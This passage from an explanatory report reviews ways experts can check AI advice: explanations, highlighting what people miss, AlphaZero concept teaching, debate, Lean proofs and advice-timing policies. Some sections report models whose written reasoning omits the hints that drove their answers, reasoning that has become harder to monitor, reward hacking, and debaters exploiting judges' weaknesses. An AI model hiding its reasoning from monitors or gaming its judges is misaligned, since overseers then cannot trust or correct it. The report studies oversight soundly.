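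Mestre also said that Claude could read parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages through software extensions. He wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent, keep user input separate from training data, and let researchers check which connected services an agent can read. He is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving unpublished results to such tools.

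## What can narrow the gap, or let experts check what they cannot work out themselves?

A radiologist who works with an AI classifier usually wants to learn what it has found in a scan or, failing that, to have some way of testing its answer. Explanations and teaching are meant to pass on some of the system's knowledge, while debate and formal proof are meant to let her check an answer without that knowledge. Her hospital can also change when it shows her the advice and what it tells her about the system's limits.

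### Do explanations help doctors spot a bad model?

If a heatmap shows that a model relied on the bones to answer a question about the lungs, a doctor has a reason to ignore the answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether doctors use such clues in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read up to nine short cases of people with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. In six others they saw a model's predictions, and The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including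 one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in that figure, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and even that difference could be due to chance. The heatmaps gave the clinicians a clue, but they mostly didn't use it. They saw only a few cases each, so the study doesn't show whether they would have learned to read the heatmaps with practice. But Chen and colleagues, drawing on several other studies, also conclude that explanations don't reliably help people tell when a system will fail, and can increase over-reliance or lead people to neglect good advice.

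### Showing experts only what they missed

Ordinary explanations describe what mattered to the model, but the expert may already know much of it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives an example in which a participant guessed that a house was worth $160,000 and the model predicted $134,900. SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs, showed that the lack of a fireplace had lowered the model's estimate by $13,300, more than any other feature. But the participant could see that the house had no fireplace and may already have allowed for that in their guess.

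The paper's new method, ILIV-SHAP, is designed to find information that people's own judgements leave out. Researchers first collect unaided estimates for many similar cases. They then calculate how accurately someone could predict the truth from those estimates alone, and how much adding the model's prediction would improve accuracy. The method divides that improvement among the model's inputs and highlights the ones that contribute most.

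The researchers tested it on 421 American adults, who each priced 12 houses before and after seeing a model's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". The model could use both, but participants didn't know what they meant. The prediction alone cut people's average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding the ordinary explanation made no real difference (5.9 points), but adding the highlights as well increased the reduction to 6.9 points.

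The one-point gain is modest, and the researchers had built the gap into the experiment. With a second model that used only the four understandable facts, people who saw highlights cut their error by 5.3 points, compared with an average of 6.0 across all conditions. So highlights may be useless or even distracting when a model has little to add. Highlights also show what people tend to miss, which may differ from what a particular person has missed.

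The researchers did not test the highlights on doctors, but they did show that the first step is possible in medicine. Using blood tests as the standard, they compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. Every model contained information that the reports lacked, and the reports contained information that every model lacked. To show its radiologists what they tend to miss, a hospital would need a similar collection of their unaided readings, with known outcomes.

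### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is itself an output, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so 39% of the time.

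Those models are old, but newer ones may not be easier to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The model's written reasoning is still worth checking for mistakes. If it gives a patient's age as 57 when the record shows 75, the doctor has found an error she can act on. If she finds no error, she has learned much less, because the model can write reasoning that looks sound but reach its answer in some other way.

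### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Explanations deal with one answer at a time. A more ambitious idea is to extract general lessons from an AI system and teach them to experts, who could then use them without the system.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. When it evaluates a position, thousands of units in its neural network each take a numerical value. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these values, meaning a particular weighting of the units. They searched for useful directions in four steps.

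1. *Find hard positions.* They compared two versions of AlphaZero of different strength and kept positions where the two preferred different moves.
2. *Find a direction that separates good plans from worse ones.* For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some inferior lines it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's values at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the values at the same step of an inferior one. They looked for a direction v that gives the preferred line at least as high a score at every step: v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ. They favoured directions that use few units, to leave out irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
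3. *Check that the concept can be taught.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. *Check that the concept is new.* They kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated another 27.1% of those left.

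To illustrate the second step, suppose the network had only two units, with values of 3 and 1 on the preferred line and 1 and 2 on the inferior line. A direction that counts only the first unit qualifies because it scores the preferred line higher, 3 to 1, but one that counts only the second unit does not, because it scores the preferred line lower, 1 to 2.

Fewer than 2% of candidate concepts passed both filters. Schut and colleagues turned concepts that passed into puzzles for four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each player first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

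| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and only then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened the defences around the enemy king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

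The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues accept that the study, with four players and about a hundred answers, is a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other strong games for the same length of time, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had noticed. The study did not test whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or won more games.

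Chess is also an unusually favourable subject for this kind of teaching, because AlphaZero is known to play better than the players learning from it, and they can test an idea by playing it. A medical classifier may be better than doctors on average and still rely on some accident of its training data, as the wolf classifier relied on snow in the background. Before teaching the medical classifier's concepts to radiologists, a hospital would have to check each one against patients' outcomes.

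Teaching also makes the system's later agreement with the expert weaker confirmation. A radiologist who learns a classifier's methods becomes better on her own, but she also judges scans more like the classifier does. The improvement seems worth the loss of independence, as long as she knows about it.

### Letting two models argue

Debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant for cases where an expert can't learn what a system knows because the subject would take years to study or the evidence is too long to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. If one system claims that a drug is safe for a patient with a 300-page record, the other can quote the line on page 212 that lists an allergy to it, so the judge needs to read only that line. The method depends on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than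 to expose a lie.

Early results in cases like this were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because it helped the honest side more.

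Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. Debate therefore seemed to help more when the judge lacked information than when the judge lacked skill.

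The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tests people on the harder problem. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a short debate and picked again.

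Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed in the consultancy group, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and had more room to improve. After the debate, they still chose the wrong statement about two times in five, which is too often for a hospital to rely on for a diagnosis.

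Two further results suggest how to make debate more useful. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but having judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident judges were also right more often. Across the single-judge and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right after a debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A judge who is still unsure after a debate therefore has good reason to ask for other evidence.

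Carro and colleagues found that using a cheaper AI model as the judge to save time is unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Debate can also help train models by giving a weak judge better grounds for deciding which answers to reward. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, or earning high marks without doing the task properly. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses even as accuracy on mathematics problems rose.

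Debate may not scale to systems far more capable than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four forms of oversight in which debate did best, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also points out that most experiments use questions with known answers, whereas debate would be most valuable on questions nobody has answered yet.

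Most professionals don't have a debate available anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge in consultancy, which has done worse than debate in experiments. A doctor could ask a second model to argue against the first. This is easy and might turn up something she can check, but it would not help with facts that neither model has. A debate over discharging the premature baby could not have shown the nurse that he tired during Wednesday's feeds, because nobody had written it down.

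### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics offers a much stronger way to check an answer, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs precisely. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many of them come with Lean proofs. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of geometric objects.

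Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and results it has already checked. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A reader who understands none of it can still know that the theorem follows, so the difference in knowledge between the model and the reader doesn't matter for that one question.

An expert still has to check that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. Suppose a model tries to prove that every number of a certain kind is even, but its definition mistakenly excludes every number. Lean will accept the proof because there are no exceptions, but the result is worthless. Finding the mistake takes someone who knows the field, though she can usually read the definitions and the theorem statement much faster than the proof.

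The checker also doesn't establish whether a result is new, interesting or useful, or credit earlier work that the result resembles. If an expert needed a day to settle those questions for each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take about three working years. For results without a formal proof, experts also have to check the reasoning themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, these results could contain errors.

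A proof can be valid without giving mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere. They then know more facts but may not understand the subject any better. Someone still has to extract a lesson from the proof, as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

Few professional questions can be settled by proof. A programmer can sometimes prove that software for calculating drug doses never exceeds a set limit, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the limit was right. No one can prove from axioms that a spot on a scan is cancer.

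### Judging first

A hospital that can't obtain better explanations or proofs can still decide when its staff see the AI's advice. The simplest measure is to have them record their own answer first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than people who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

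Doctors who answer first sometimes change their minds after seeing an AI's advice, though the clinical studies of disagreement suggested they may be reluctant to. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain, answered questions about what to do, read GPT-4's recommendations and answered again. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Every doctor answered first, so the trial can't show whether that order is better than seeing the AI's advice first. The earlier trial that varied whether the clinician or the AI gave the first opinion found little difference.

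The best argument for having radiologists read a scan before they see the classifier's output may be the record of disagreements this lets the hospital build, more than any immediate gain in accuracy. A radiologist needs that record to judge the classifier's next flag, and a method like ILIV-SHAP needs the same first readings to identify what she misses.

### Holding advice back

A hospital might also hide the classifier's uncertain predictions, since only the confident ones tended to help in the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

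Invented numbers can illustrate the benefit of hiding a classifier's uncertain predictions. Suppose radiologists working alone are right about 80% of scans. Out of 1,000 scans, the classifier makes confident predictions on 600, which raise the radiologists' accuracy on those scans to 90%, and uncertain predictions on the other 400, which lower it to 77%. If the hospital shows every prediction, the radiologists get 848 scans right. If it hides the uncertain ones, they get 860 right and also practice on 400 scans without help.

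The real gain could be smaller, because radiologists would soon work out that a missing prediction means the classifier was unsure, and they might react to that too. Hiding advice could also be hard to defend if a patient later learned that the hospital's software had put his risk of cancer at 40% and nobody had told his doctor. It would be wise to test the rule on past cases and to let doctors see the hidden prediction once they have given their answer.

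### Writing down what a system does not know

Sometimes a single line of documentation is enough to narrow the gap. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist would have known that the classifier had not used the blood count if a note beside the prediction had read "image only".

Useful documentation would also include what the developer knows about the system's data, weaknesses and updates. The hospital would have to use its own records to add how often the system is right when it flags something a doctor did not see.

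Even accurate information about a system's limits may not improve decisions, as Holstein and colleagues found with house prices. Documentation can also be wrong or out of date, and its figures may not hold at every hospital, as happened with the original Epic sepsis model. Someone also has to read the documentation, and if that person is a go-between who doesn't understand the system, they may replace its output with their own opinion, as the Dutch intelligence officers did.

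Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could take over some of this work by tracking the evidence, assumptions and known limits behind a decision and showing the team what remains uncertain. This is a research proposal, and the tracking system would also need checking.

The table matches each remedy to the cause it addresses. None of these remedies gives a model the know-how that its training labels left out, which requires better labels or a person who still has the skill. Having experts judge before they see the AI's advice and holding that advice back do not close any gap in knowledge, but both limit the damage when nobody can close the gap.

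| Remedy | Cause of the gap it addresses | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | Opacity | Did little to protect clinicians from biased models (Jabbour and colleagues) | Show what influenced the model, not whether it was right to be influenced |
| Highlighting what people miss | People and models use the same facts differently | About one percentage point less error in house prices | Untested on professionals; needs records of unaided judgements |
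| Teaching concepts | The system is better at processing the same facts | Four grandmasters went from 25% to 47% (Schut and colleagues) | Tiny sample; someone must confirm that each concept is sound |
| Debate | Facts that the system has and the judge lacks; to a lesser extent, skill | Human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | Judges are still often wrong; can't supply unrecorded facts |
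| Formal proof | Opacity, and reasoning too hard for the reader to follow | Lean checks every step of a proof | Works only for precisely stated claims; experts must check the statement |
| Judging first | None directly; reduces over-reliance and creates a record of disagreements | Less over-reliance among online participants | Takes time, and may make some experts cling to a wrong answer |
| Holding advice back | None directly; keeps harmful advice out of the decision | Uncertain predictions tended to harm radiologists' accuracy (Agarwal and colleagues) | Also hides some good advice |
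| Documentation | Facts the model never received, and facts that developers know and users don't | Mixed results from telling people what a model lacks (Holstein and colleagues) | Can be wrong, out of date or unread |
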